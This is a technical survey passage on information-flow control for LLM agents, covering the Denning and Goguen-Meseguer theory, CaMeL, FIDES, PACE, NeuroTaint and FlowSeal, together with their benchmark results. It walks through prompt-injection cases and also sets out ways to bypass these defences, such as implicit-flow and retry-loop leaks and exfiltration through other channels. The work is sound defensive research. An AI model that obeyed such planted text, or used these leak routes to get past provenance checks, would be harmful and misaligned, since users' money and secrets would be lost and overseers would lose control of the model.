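Information-flow control labels each piece of data by its source, passes the label on to whatever a program derives from that data, and checks the label before the data can have a consequential effect. An image from a stranger's web page is untrusted whatever it shows, so this method doesn't depend on recognising an attack, unlike the content checks that many of the attacks described so far got past. Computer scientists worked out the basic theory for ordinary programs in the 1970s and 1980s. Much of it carries over to agents, but it is hard to tell which data a language model used to reach a result.

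### Labels and how they combine

Access controls decide who may open a file, but they don't follow its contents afterwards. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, addressed this gap by assigning files, variables and users to security classes. In this model, A → B means that information in class A may move to class B. A combining operator, written ⊔ here, gives the class of a value computed from several others. A program that computes a value from a₁, …, aₙ and stores it in b is secure only if

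class(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ class(aₙ) → class(b).

Denning showed that, under mild assumptions, the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a least upper bound. The operator ⊔ gives this bound, which is the lowest class that both may flow into. The assumptions mostly follow from consistency. For example, if a program may store a + b in c, the rules must also let it store a alone in c, because b might be zero.

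The flow relation is also transitive, meaning that if A may flow to B and B may flow to C, then A may flow to C. A sequence of operations is therefore secure if each operation is, so with correct labels, checking every step is enough to cover a chain of any length. Content checks don't provide this guarantee, because each step of a chained injection can look harmless.

A confidentiality label marks how secret data is, so that private data doesn't reach outsiders. An integrity label marks how trustworthy data is, so that a stranger's text doesn't control important actions. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) writes both as one set that can contain U (untrusted) and S (secret). Combining two values merges their sets, so a summary of a stranger's email and a private salary list carries {U, S}. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that plan before they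 act, instead ranks more trusted data higher and gives a result the lowest integrity among its inputs, which has the same effect.

The checks happen at sinks, the operations where data has consequences, such as a payment, a file write or an outgoing message. A payment tool might reject any input labelled U, and an email tool might block anything labelled S from being sent to an outsider.

### Explicit and implicit flows

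Data can influence a result without appearing in it. Denning's example is the statement "if a = 0 then b := c". When the assignment runs, the value of c moves into b, which is an explicit flow. Information about a also reaches b through an implicit flow, even when the assignment doesn't run, because someone who finds b unchanged may be able to infer that a was not 0.

To catch implicit flows, tracking software can keep a label for the program's current position, known as the program-counter label (pc). Inside a branch whose condition is untrusted, this label is U, and everything the program does there inherits it. In *SPA*, the label of a step s with inputs x₁, …, xₙ is

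label(s) = pc ⊔ label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ).

An agent that copies a payee's account number from a poisoned email creates an explicit flow. The flow is implicit if the agent pays the correct payee because a poisoned email claims that money is due, and software that tracks only copied values would miss it.

### Noninterference

Labels are a means of securing a property called noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined it for a machine with several users. Let w be a sequence of commands, out(w, u) what user u sees after those commands, and P_G(w) the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. Group G does not interfere with group G′ if

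out(w, u) = out(P_G(w), u)

for every sequence w and every user u in G′. In words, nothing that G does makes any difference to what G′ sees. Suppose the commands for creating, changing and deleting a certain file don't interfere with a user, and the file doesn't exist at the start. The machine will then always tell that user that there is no such file, whatever other people do with those commands.

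To apply this to prompt injection, put the attacker in the place of G and the agent's payments in the place of what G′ sees. Whatever the attacker writes, the payments must stay the same. A language model's output also varies by chance, so the comparison has to be between probabilities. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, give a version for secrets. Let D(c, s) be the probability distribution of everything the agent sends out in context c when the secret is s. They require

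d(D(c, s₀), D(c, s₁)) ≤ δ

for every context c and every pair of secrets s₀ and s₁, where d measures the distance between two distributions and δ is the tolerance.

Because noninterference compares runs, no single run can establish it. Each matched pair of clean and attacked runs from Claude Code and Codex provides one such comparison, with one planted text. Noninterference requires the result to hold for every text the attacker could plant. Testing can't cover all of them, so a guarantee needs a proof about the tracking software.

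### The refund case, step by step

A lattice with two integrity labels, T (trusted) and U (untrusted), is enough to analyse the refund attack. Data may flow from T to U but not from U to T, and combining any data with U data gives U data. The user's task and the shop's records start as T, while the payment tool's responses start as U because an attacker can add text to them. Liu and colleagues make much the same assumptions in their threat model. Suppose the agent takes the order, amount and payee from the records, and the payment tool accepts only T data.

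| Step | What it depends on | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Issue the first refund | Task (T), records (T) | T, so the payment goes through |
| Read the response and its false digest | Payment tool's response (U) | U |
| Look up the order, amount and payee | Records (T) | T |
| Conclude that an earlier refund never arrived | Digest (U), records (T) | U |
| Decide to refund that order again | Conclusion (U), task (T) | U |
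| Fill in the payment details | Records (T) | T |
| Issue the payment | Details (T), decision (U) | U, so the payment tool refuses |

Every detail of the last payment is trusted, so software that tracked only explicit flows would allow it. The program-counter label stops it because the agent pays only if the digest is true. The agent's cross-checks don't change the label, since the matching records confirm who would receive a refund and how much, but not that a refund is due.

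The strict policy prevents the loss without detecting anything wrong with the digest, but it would treat an accurate response the same way. If the agent decides on the second of the two permitted refunds after reading the response to the first, that decision is also U, and the policy blocks a legitimate payment. The agent could avoid this by deciding on both refunds before sending either, but then it couldn't react to anything in the first response, including a genuine failure.

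### Why cautious labels spread

The table assumes that the software can determine which inputs each decision used. This is possible in an ordinary program because each line names its variables, but a call to a language model doesn't identify which inputs it used. *GIF* (2026) describes the call as mixing instructions, documents, private context and earlier outputs into a new distribution over text, and any of these may have affected any word.

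For now, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), the only safe assumption is that a model's output carries every label in its input. In the refund case, this makes even the lookup untrusted. The agent reads the genuine records while the digest is still in its prompt, so the order number it writes into the payment call is also labeled U.

The output then becomes part of the next prompt, and the labels accumulate. If each result in a run of 25 tool calls independently had a 5% chance of coming from an untrusted source, only 28% of runs would remain trusted to the end (0.95²⁵). Eventually nearly everything carries every label, and the labels no longer help distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this label creep. Denning describes the same problem in an older system, ADEPT, where a process's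 class depended on all the files it had opened and never fell.

One remedy is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. In Willison's dual-LLM pattern, a privileged model plans and calls the tools, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted data and can only return values. CaMeL and FIDES, both of which have measured results, build on this separation. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* found that dividing work among more agents reduces the spread of labels, but the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents, from 10 possible pairs among five agents to 190 among twenty.

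Another approach is to measure how strongly each input affected the output. *GIF* makes a small change to the numerical representation of one part of the input and estimates how much information about that change reaches the output. A policy could then ignore weak influences, but whether that is safe depends on how much harm a small amount of information can do.

### Endorsement and declassification

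Some tasks can't be done under a strict policy. Garby and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50. The details come from the web, but the payment tool accepts only trusted data, so somebody has to make an exception. Such exceptions include endorsement, which relabels untrusted data as trusted, and declassification, which relabels secret data as public.

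An exception can be narrow. In another of their examples, an agent asks a quarantined model to sort an email into one of a fixed set of categories, then uses the category as the subject of its reply. The program endorses the category only after checking that it belongs to the set. A malicious email can change which category the model picks but can't insert its own text. With n categories, the attacker controls at most log₂ n bits, or 3 bits for eight categories.

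Limiting how many bits untrusted data can influence doesn't limit the damage, though. Suppose the shop's software reduced each payment response to a single field, either "delivered" or "returned", and endorsed that field. The false digest could still flip its one bit, and the agent would issue the refund. A rule that ignored weak influences would have the same problem.

Exceptions need closer review than the rest of the system because later checks rely on them. Once a program endorses a value, the payment tool treats it as trusted, and the new label doesn't show where the value came from. Garby and colleagues criticise systems that build exceptions into their tracking rules, since an auditor looking at one run can't tell an intended exception from a leak. They prefer an explicit instruction in the agent's program that a reviewer can find. In their own agent, the model decides on endorsements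 while writing its plan, before it reads any outside data, so planted text can't influence those decisions, although the plan can still endorse too much.

### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues put these ideas into LLMbda, a small formal programming language for agents, which they first described in February 2026. Every value carries a label. A program can send a message to a language model, receive a reply, clear the conversation or work in a temporary copy of it. The conversation has its own label, which covers every message sent to the model. If the model replies with code, that code runs under the conversation's label, so code the model writes after reading a malicious web page is untrusted from the start.

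They proved that every program in the language satisfies a form of noninterference, and they checked the proof by computer in Lean. Take two starting states that differ only in data that a given observer may not see, and let μ and ν be the probabilities of the results that the observer could see from each. These can add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish or hit a policy check that stops them. The theorem guarantees that there is a single distribution ω, also adding up to at most 1, with

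μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q)

for every result q. If both programs always finish, this forces μ and ν to be identical. Otherwise, the distance between them is at most the average of their chances of not finishing. If each is stopped 10% of the time, the observer's results can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

The proof does not assume that the model resists injection. In a plan without endorsements, even a model that the attacker fully controls can do only what the checks in the trusted tools allow. Endorsement weakens this protection, but Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing untrusted data can't be used to leak secrets.

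Such a guarantee covers only the flows that are tracked, and it's easy to miss some. Denning discusses a program by Fenton that shows how a branch that never runs can leak a secret. At the start of the program, a is secret, while b and c are public and both false.

| Instruction | If a is true | If a is false |
|---|---|---|
| If a is false, set c to true | Skipped: c stays false and public | c becomes true and secret |
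| If c is false, set b to true | b becomes true and stays public | Skipped: b stays false and public |
| Result | b is true and public | b is false and public |

In both cases b ends up equal to the secret but labeled public. The software raises c's label only when it runs the assignment to c, and it skips that assignment when a is true. Garby and colleagues found the same flaw in CaMeL. CaMeL blocks a program that checks whether the user's bank balance exceeds a threshold and sends an email only if it does. But if the program first passes the condition through two variables, CaMeL lets the email through, and the recipient learns that the balance is above the threshold.

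Denning proposed closing this gap by having the compiler add the missing label changes to the program. *SPA* instead checks a plan before it runs and gives both branches of a condition the same label. LLMbda also closes the gap, by stopping a program before it adds to a public conversation from inside a branch that depends on a secret, even if that run would have been safe.

They found another gap outside CaMeL's tracking. Whether a policy check stops a run can depend on a secret, so each run may reveal one bit, a leak that is acceptable under most theories of information flow. But CaMeL sits inside an ordinary retry loop that carries no labels, so an attacker could use repeated attempts to extract the whole secret one bit at a time.

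LLMbda relies on developers to label the sources correctly and put a check at every sensitive sink. Its proof also treats all data sources as part of the program, whereas a real agent depends on outside tools and websites.

### Checks before installation

Tracking every run takes a lot of resources, so it would help if a reviewer could inspect a skill once and then exempt it from supervision. Li and colleagues proved that some kinds of inspection can never justify that exemption.

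Their example is a skill for sending email. Its code always calls the email tool with whatever text the model supplies, and a written description contains instructions for composing that text. The safe version's description specifies a fixed template, while the leaking version's includes an instruction to add a password or similar credential from the model's context. Both versions have the same code and interface, so inspecting only those can't distinguish them.

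The theorem concerns a gate that decides, for each place where a skill can send data out, whether to supervise it at run time or exempt it. The gate is sound if it never exempts a place where a secret could change the outgoing data by more than the tolerance δ. There are two conditions:

- C1: the inspection reaches the same judgement about a safe version and a leaking version of the skill.
- C2: the attacker can produce a context in which the leaking version, if exempted, violates the limit δ.

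The gate's decision about the skill depends only on the judgement, so by C1 it must treat both versions alike. If it exempted them, then by C2 the leaking version would violate the limit, and the gate would not be sound. A sound gate must therefore supervise both versions, including the safe one.

The theorem depends mainly on C1. For inspections of code and interface, C1 holds whenever a safe version and a leaking version with the same code exist. For inspections that also read the description, C1 holds only if an attacker can change the description's meaning without changing what the inspection extracts. A careful reader would probably notice an open request for a password, and the theorem doesn't apply to a reader who can tell the versions apart. Experiments are needed to measure how often reviewers miss subtler wording.

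Inspecting the code is sometimes enough. The gate can safely exempt code if the code fixes what goes out regardless of any secret and the model's choice of inputs doesn't depend on a secret. A library call with hard-coded inputs can qualify. The mail skill doesn't, because the model composes the message from a context that may contain secrets.

Li and colleagues conclude that software should decide whether to allow a tool call just before the tool runs, as their own system, PACE, does. At that point, the software has the exact recipient and text and a record of what the agent has read, and it can still stop the call. Their theorem covers leaked secrets. The same reasoning seems to apply to unauthorised payments, but they didn't prove this.

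### What labels can't settle

If the labels are right, the tracking is complete and nothing is endorsed, an attacker can't change a protected action by adding more steps, rewording the injected text or moving it into an image. That is a much stronger result than any detector offers. Researchers would still have to measure how many useful tasks an agent could finish, how often developers would mislabel a source, and how many endorsements ordinary work would require.

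Some harms also involve no untrusted source. In the file-archive case, the user asked for every step, so every integrity label would be T and the agent would still delete the last copy. Goguen and Meseguer likewise excluded breaches in which someone infers forbidden information from facts they are allowed to see.

False statements from a source the task requires are even harder to stop. Garby and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to read a text file and pay as it instructs. An attacker replaces the contents with a different payment request, which passes every check once the agent endorses the file. Refusing to endorse the file would stop the attack, but it would also prevent the agent from completing the task. Garby and colleagues regard this as a general limit of information-flow defences, because the agent could stop the payment only by judging the file's contents.

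The refund case has the same structure. A processor sometimes returns a refund, and a shop might reasonably want its agent to send the money again. If a genuine notice and a forged one arrive through the same channel, they carry the same label, so any rule based on labels alone must accept both or reject both. More precise labels would help if the processor's notices came through a channel that attackers can't write to, such as a signed message. Otherwise someone has to check the claim against other evidence.

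*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes evidence that influences a decision from evidence that supports it. A false memory can cause an action without supporting it. Labels track influence, but to decide whether the digest was a good enough reason for the extra refund, an auditor would also have to judge support, and none of these theorems provides a way to do that.

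## Tests of systems that enforce provenance rules

Researchers have built provenance rules into working agents to measure how many useful tasks the agents still finish when software enforces the rules, which a proof about labels can't show. They tested most of these agents on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks set in a simulated office workspace, travel service, bank and Slack (a messaging service for teams). Its attacks plant instructions in the data that tools return.

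### The dual-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed the division of work described earlier, between a privileged model that has the tools and a quarantined model that reads the untrusted text. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between them. A request to summarise the latest email would run like this:

1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name VAR1.
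2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1 without seeing what it contains.
3. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary but can't reach the privileged model, which calls the tools. The controller may show that model an answer only if software can verify it, for instance by checking that it is one of a fixed set of categories.

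Willison proposed this design without testing it and called it "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats it. It also relies on the user's own message being safe, so an attacker can get around it by tricking the user into pasting in a malicious passage.

Even a correct implementation can send data to an attacker. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the name of the document. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes. If an attacker has replaced Bob's address there, the assistant follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction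 for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits researchers at Google DeepMind with pointing out this flaw.

### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) introduced CaMeL. In this system, a privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python before the model receives any untrusted data. A custom interpreter runs the program and records which values each variable came from. Every value has capabilities, which are tags for its source and its permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the inputs against that tool's policy.

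In Bob's case, the program reads the notes, has the quarantined model extract the address, and passes it to the email tool. The address is treated as untrusted because it came from the notes. If the policy allows only trusted recipients, the interpreter stops and can ask the user to approve the address. An edit to the notes can't add a step to the program, and it can't redirect the document without triggering this check.

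*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection of the kind CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives CaMeL's completion rate as 67% but doesn't name the model, so the two figures may come from different versions of the test.

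These results depend on policies that people must write and maintain. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this burden and the risk that users who see too many approval requests will accept them all. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that strong guarantees are difficult in Python because errors can change the order in which a program runs. It recommends a language designed for security, and LLMbda, the formal language described earlier, is one.

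Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that switching on its policy checks halved the number of tasks it completed. Their own agent, written in LLMbda, always had its checks on but completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without checks. It resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 runs.

### FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the usual agent loop. The model still chooses one tool call at a time and can change its plan after each result. FIDES labels every message, tool result and argument for integrity and confidentiality, and keeps a label for the conversation as a whole. Each round then works as follows:

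1. A tool returns data, which may have a different label on each field.
2. FIDES shows the model the fields that are no more restricted than the conversation so far. It stores the others and shows only variable names in their place.
3. The model chooses the next tool call and uses variable names wherever it needs the hidden data.
4. FIDES fills in the hidden data and checks the labels of the call and its arguments against the tool's policy.
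5. If the call passes, the tool runs. Otherwise FIDES blocks it and informs the model, which can try something else.

FIDES labels the decision to call a tool separately from the call's arguments, so a messaging tool can require a trusted decision to send and a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text as the message. This lets an agent send a manager a summary of strangers' emails, because the quarantined model writes the summary and the main model passes it on without reading it. A malicious email could still distort the summary, and FIDES wouldn't treat that as a violation.

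Confidentiality labels can list permitted readers. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an agent is answering Alex's emails. One email, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales, and another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of its reply are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't send the reply to Marco without approval.

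Some tasks require a decision based on untrusted data, such as creating a calendar event only if an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can have the quarantined model answer yes or no and reveal only that answer to the main model. The label records that the answer carries at most one bit of information, and a policy may accept it for that reason. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo test, so the results don't show how safe it is.

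Costa and colleagues ran the test with GPT-4o and compared FIDES with a basic agent that had the same labels and policy checks but couldn't hide data in variables. The injection counts below exclude cases that AgentDojo scored as successes but the researchers rejected on inspection. The other columns give the percentage of user tasks completed when there was no attack, and the last column is the mean of the four settings.

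| Agent | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES's task completion rate was 8 points higher than that of the basic agent with checks. But it was 34 points lower than the unprotected agent's. Some of that loss came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES's rate was 16 points higher than the basic agent's when both had checks, and only 6.3 points lower when neither did. Other losses were intentional, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids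 when the file is untrusted.

The zero in the injections column depends on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every attack route in the test. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but a developer labelling a real mailbox has to do so without knowing which fields future attacks will use.

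The completion rates include some lucky guesses. In one task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, which FIDES had hidden. It decided a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without checking the description. AgentDojo counted the task as complete, and the agent hadn't broken any rule.

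FIDES should stop the refund attack if the shop labels the payment tool's responses as untrusted. The false digest would then be in a variable that the agent doesn't see. If the agent opened the variable, the whole conversation would become untrusted and the payment tool would reject the next refund, even if it was legitimate.

### PACE

Li and colleagues, who proved that inspecting a skill before installation can be insufficient, built PACE to check each call just before it runs. It works in four phases:

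1. Propose: PACE freezes the call's arguments so that the agent can't alter them, and adds the call to a graph of where data has come from and gone. It also lists the call's concrete effects, such as a message to a particular address.
2. Cut and certify: a path check looks for a route through the graph from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect, and finds the cheapest way to sever it. In practice this usually means blocking the call. Separately, an effect check compares the listed effects with what the user authorised.
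3. Enforce: PACE allows, alters or blocks the call.
4. Finalize: PACE records what happened and updates the graph for the next call.

For the effect check, PACE derives permissions from the user's authenticated request alone. These permissions can limit the purpose, resources, arguments, budget and duration of an action, and nothing the agent reads later can widen them.

Li and colleagues describe two versions of PACE, which differ in what happens when the checks disagree. PACE-C, which has the full guarantee, keeps the path check's block and rechecks any call it has altered. PACE-P can restore a blocked call if the effect check approves it. It can also let some low-impact calls through and run certain pre-approved repairs without rechecking the result. All the experiments used PACE-P, which has the guarantee only for calls that meet the theorem's conditions.

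The PACE researchers' own breakdown suggests why the stricter version would be hard to use. They ran 1,167 cases on the model Qwen 3.8 27B with different parts of PACE switched on. The full system also includes a component that adjusts how PACE applies its decisions, to avoid needless refusals. AgentDyn and PASB are two of the study's eight benchmarks, and all figures are percentages.

| Measure | No defence | Path check only | Effect check only | Full PACE-P |
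|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, attacks that succeeded | 37.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AgentDojo, tasks completed | 76.8 | 13.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| AgentDyn, attacks that succeeded | 25.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| AgentDyn, tasks completed | 66.7 | 0.0 | 36.7 | 33.3 |
| PASB, attacks that succeeded | 41.4 | 31.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Used alone, the path check stopped AgentDyn's attacks, but only by stopping ordinary tasks too. It identified something to sever in 5,842 of 6,647 calls (88%), an example of the label creep that theory predicts. PACE-P recovers some of the lost work by letting the effect check override the path check. Its measured security therefore comes mostly from comparing actions with the user's request, and less from tracing data. Li and colleagues also found that several partial versions matched the full version on security.

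In tests on the complete benchmarks with three models, PACE-P alone had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons with published defences, tied for lowest in 14 and had a higher rate in 3. Its utility was at most three points below that of an undefended agent, but the loss can be larger with other mixes of tasks. In the smaller set of cases above, completion on AgentDyn fell by half. Even when PACE-P has the lowest rate, many attacks can still succeed. On the harder version of InjecAgent with GPT-5.6 Luna, 30.8% of attacks succeeded against PACE-P, compared with 50.5% without a defence.

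The study also retests CaMeL on newer models. For each model, the table shows the success rate of the most effective group of AgentDojo attacks and then the share of user tasks completed, both in per cent.

| Defence | Qwen 3.8 27B | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 / 62.6 | 99.8 / 75.7 | 100.0 / 73.8 |
| CaMeL | 0.3 / 35.1 | 28.1 / 60.0 | 36.1 / 57.0 |
| PACE-P | 0.0 / 59.7 | 5.1 / 75.3 | 8.1 / 72.1 |

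CaMeL's rates of 28% and 36% are hard to reconcile with the original finding that no covered injection succeeded. Those rates cover only the most effective group of attacks, and the retest's policies may have differed from the original ones. Scoring could also explain some of the difference, because Costa and colleagues found that AgentDojo sometimes counts an attack as successful when the policy blocked the tool call. On AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks, CaMeL completed no tasks with two of the models and under 4% with the third. A program written before the agent has seen any data is probably poorly suited to such tasks.

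FIDES did even worse on WASP, a benchmark that uses web pages. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 23.8% of the time with FIDES and 4.8% of the time without any defence. There is no obvious reason a label check would make an agent more vulnerable, so this result may reflect how the researchers adapted FIDES to the benchmark.

In the refund case, PACE would treat everything a tool returns as untrusted, including the shop's genuine records. The path check would therefore probably flag all three refunds, and PACE-P would restore the ones that the effect check approved. The attack would fail if the permissions named the two eligible orders, but it could succeed if they covered refunds in general.

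### Influence through paraphrase and memory

PACE can detect secret data that the agent has copied or re-encoded in a standard way, but not data that the agent has paraphrased, translated or split up. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, a system for tracing these less direct forms of influence. NeuroTaint examines the agent's log after a run, so it can identify the source of a harmful action but can't prevent the action.

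NeuroTaint builds a graph of the sources the agent read, the tools it called and the entries it wrote to memory. It saves the origin of each memory entry and restores that origin when the agent retrieves the entry, even in a later session. For every sensitive action, it then checks whether the words or meaning match an earlier source. If it finds no match, it considers what the agent would have done if a source had been missing or had contained neutral text. A change in the agent's decision is evidence that the source influenced it.

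One test case shows why the last step is necessary. A poisoned search result contains an instruction to submit findings to an outside address before running any code, and the agent switches to a different tool and sends out its research results. The data it sends may not contain any words from the search result, so comparing the texts would miss the connection. In another case, the agent stores a confidential forecast and puts it in a report three days later, when the original document is no longer in view.

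Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own collection of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Of the flows NeuroTaint reported, 92.1% were real, and it found 93.5% of all real flows. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. The comparison favours NeuroTaint because the two systems do different jobs. FIDES restricts what may follow from an untrusted source whether or not harmful content gets through, which can count as a false alarm on a benchmark of actual influence. FIDES also cannot check a label in a later session unless someone has stored it with the memory.

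NeuroTaint could probably trace the extra refund to the false digest, because an agent that read a neutral response would have had no reason to pay it. But it would trace a payment based on a genuine notice in the same way, and Cai and colleagues leave the user to decide whether a reported flow is harmful. A single imagined or repeated run can also mislead, because Jia and colleagues often saw agents act differently from the same starting point.

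### Privacy leaks without planted instructions

Provenance rules can also help when nobody has injected anything. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, studied personal agents that hold private information and deal with outsiders who want it. They tested three kinds of attack that use only ordinary requests:

- The outsider invites the agent to contribute to a shared document, so that disclosing the information looks like collaboration.
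- The outsider asks the agent to tidy a list of true and false records, and learns which are true from the ones it refuses to delete.
- The outsider makes the request through one channel and receives the information through another, so that the agent doesn't connect the two.

These attacks were first tried on an agent with detailed written rules for checking identity and consent. They extracted 43.8% to 75.6% of the private items, compared with 1.9% to 3.0% for the attacks that those rules were written to stop. The rules applied when someone requested information, but the agent didn't recognise these interactions as requests.

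The researchers' own defence, FlowSeal, doesn't depend on that recognition. It labels each record with its owner and intercepts every tool call that would write or share something. When a call might reveal a protected record, a separate language model compares the record with the proposed output, without seeing the conversation. Leakage through the shared document fell from 52.2% to 0.5%, and leakage across all the tests was at most 3.3%. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks with FlowSeal, compared with 75.9% with the best competing defence. In a live test with Gmail and the note-taking service Notion, leakage through the list of records was zero, down from 34.7% with an earlier defence.

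Shim and colleagues excluded prompt injection, so these rates provide little evidence about planted content. The final comparison still relies on a language model, although the outsider can't talk to it directly.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most results so far come from attacks that existed before the defence did, and such results can be misleading. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks designed to defeat them. The attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences, although many had originally reported rates near zero. Those defences relied on prompts, special training or detectors. Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have mostly tested systems such as CaMeL and FIDES with fixed attacks too, so the low attack success rates reported for these systems might not hold either.

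Progent checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a set of rules. It doesn't track where the arguments came from, so tests of it are only indirect evidence about provenance systems. One adaptive test used an agent running the small model Qwen2.5-7B on three of AgentDojo's four settings. The average attack success rate was 25.8% without a defence. With Progent, it was 4.2% for the original attack and 2.6% for an attack adapted to Progent.

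The drop from 4.2% to 2.6% suggests the adapted attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues think the wording meant to get past Progent also made the agent less likely to obey. They tried only one hand-written attack of this kind, and in the workspace setting no attack succeeded even without a defence. Progent also lowered task completion from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls.

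Li and colleagues ran an adaptive test of PACE themselves, on 30 AgentDojo cases with one model and up to 50 attempts per case. The attacker succeeded in 21 cases against an undefended agent and in none against PACE-P. With so few cases, the true success rate against PACE-P could still be substantial, and the 95% confidence interval they report extends to 11.4%. Every case involved an action outside the user's authority, so the test didn't cover attacks that misuse authority the user has granted, as the refund attack may.

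A system's policies can be easier to attack than the software that enforces them. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tested an agent whose actions must fit a policy. With ideal policies, an adaptive attacker never succeeded. When a language model selected the policy, the attacker succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios, more than fixed attacks did, but still never succeeded in the other three settings.

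No outside team seems to have published a comparable adaptive test of FIDES. The closest for CaMeL is by Garby and colleagues, who found the two leaks described earlier, one through a branch that never runs and the other through an untracked retry loop. CaMeL's developers had also demonstrated two indirect leaks in their own system. All of these attacks compromise secrecy without needing to change the agent's plan, so they don't show that planted text can take control of a CaMeL agent.

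### Images, memory and several agents

Screenshots are difficult for a system that fixes its plan in advance, because the agent has to look at an untrusted screen to know where to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to agents that work from screenshots. The FIDES version completed 33.3% of 60 tasks on the first try and 66.7% within five tries, and the CaMeL version performed about as well. The token overhead was 1.88 times the undefended agent's usage for CaMeL and 29.6 times for FIDES, which resends the full history to the planning model at every step.

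A fixed plan keeps an image from adding new steps, but the image can still change what an approved click does. The researchers therefore added checks that compare the screenshot with the page's code or ask several models about it. An attack with a misleading cookie notice got past the code check on one type of advertising banner. Another, which altered an image's pixels, got past even the strictest check, which the researchers had set to favour security and accept many false alarms. These checks depend on judging content, so they don't offer the guarantee that labels provide.

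Tests of the other systems provide less evidence about images. Cai and colleagues exclude image attacks from NeuroTaint's scope, and the AgentDojo results for CaMeL and FIDES come from tasks in which tools return text.

NeuroTaint has the most direct evidence on memory, since its test cases include influence across sessions. PACE takes a simpler approach and treats any memory record as untrusted when the agent retrieves it. This should limit the harm from a poisoned entry, but it also treats the user's real preferences as untrusted. PACE's record of past calls covers a single run, and Li and colleagues leave lasting records across distributed systems to future work.

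A guarantee for each agent doesn't protect a group of agents working together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) connects a database agent, an orchestrator and an email agent, all built on CaMeL. The first two receive planted text from their tools and correctly treat it as data. But the email agent receives the text in a message from another agent, and its privileged model reads it directly, as it would a user's request. The text can then change the email agent's plan and make it send out private information. To prevent this, the message would have to carry the text's provenance label.

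In their survey, Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that evaluates the complete chain of provenance.

### Use in products

FIDES is the closest to everyday use of the systems described here. In *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), Microsoft announced in May that FIDES was part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. FIDES is experimental, and developers have to switch it on.

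Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts problem reports on GitHub. A malicious report contains instructions to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a public comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file but labels the contents private. It then stops the attack by blocking the comment, because comments are public. Depending on the settings, the user can see an explanation and override the block.

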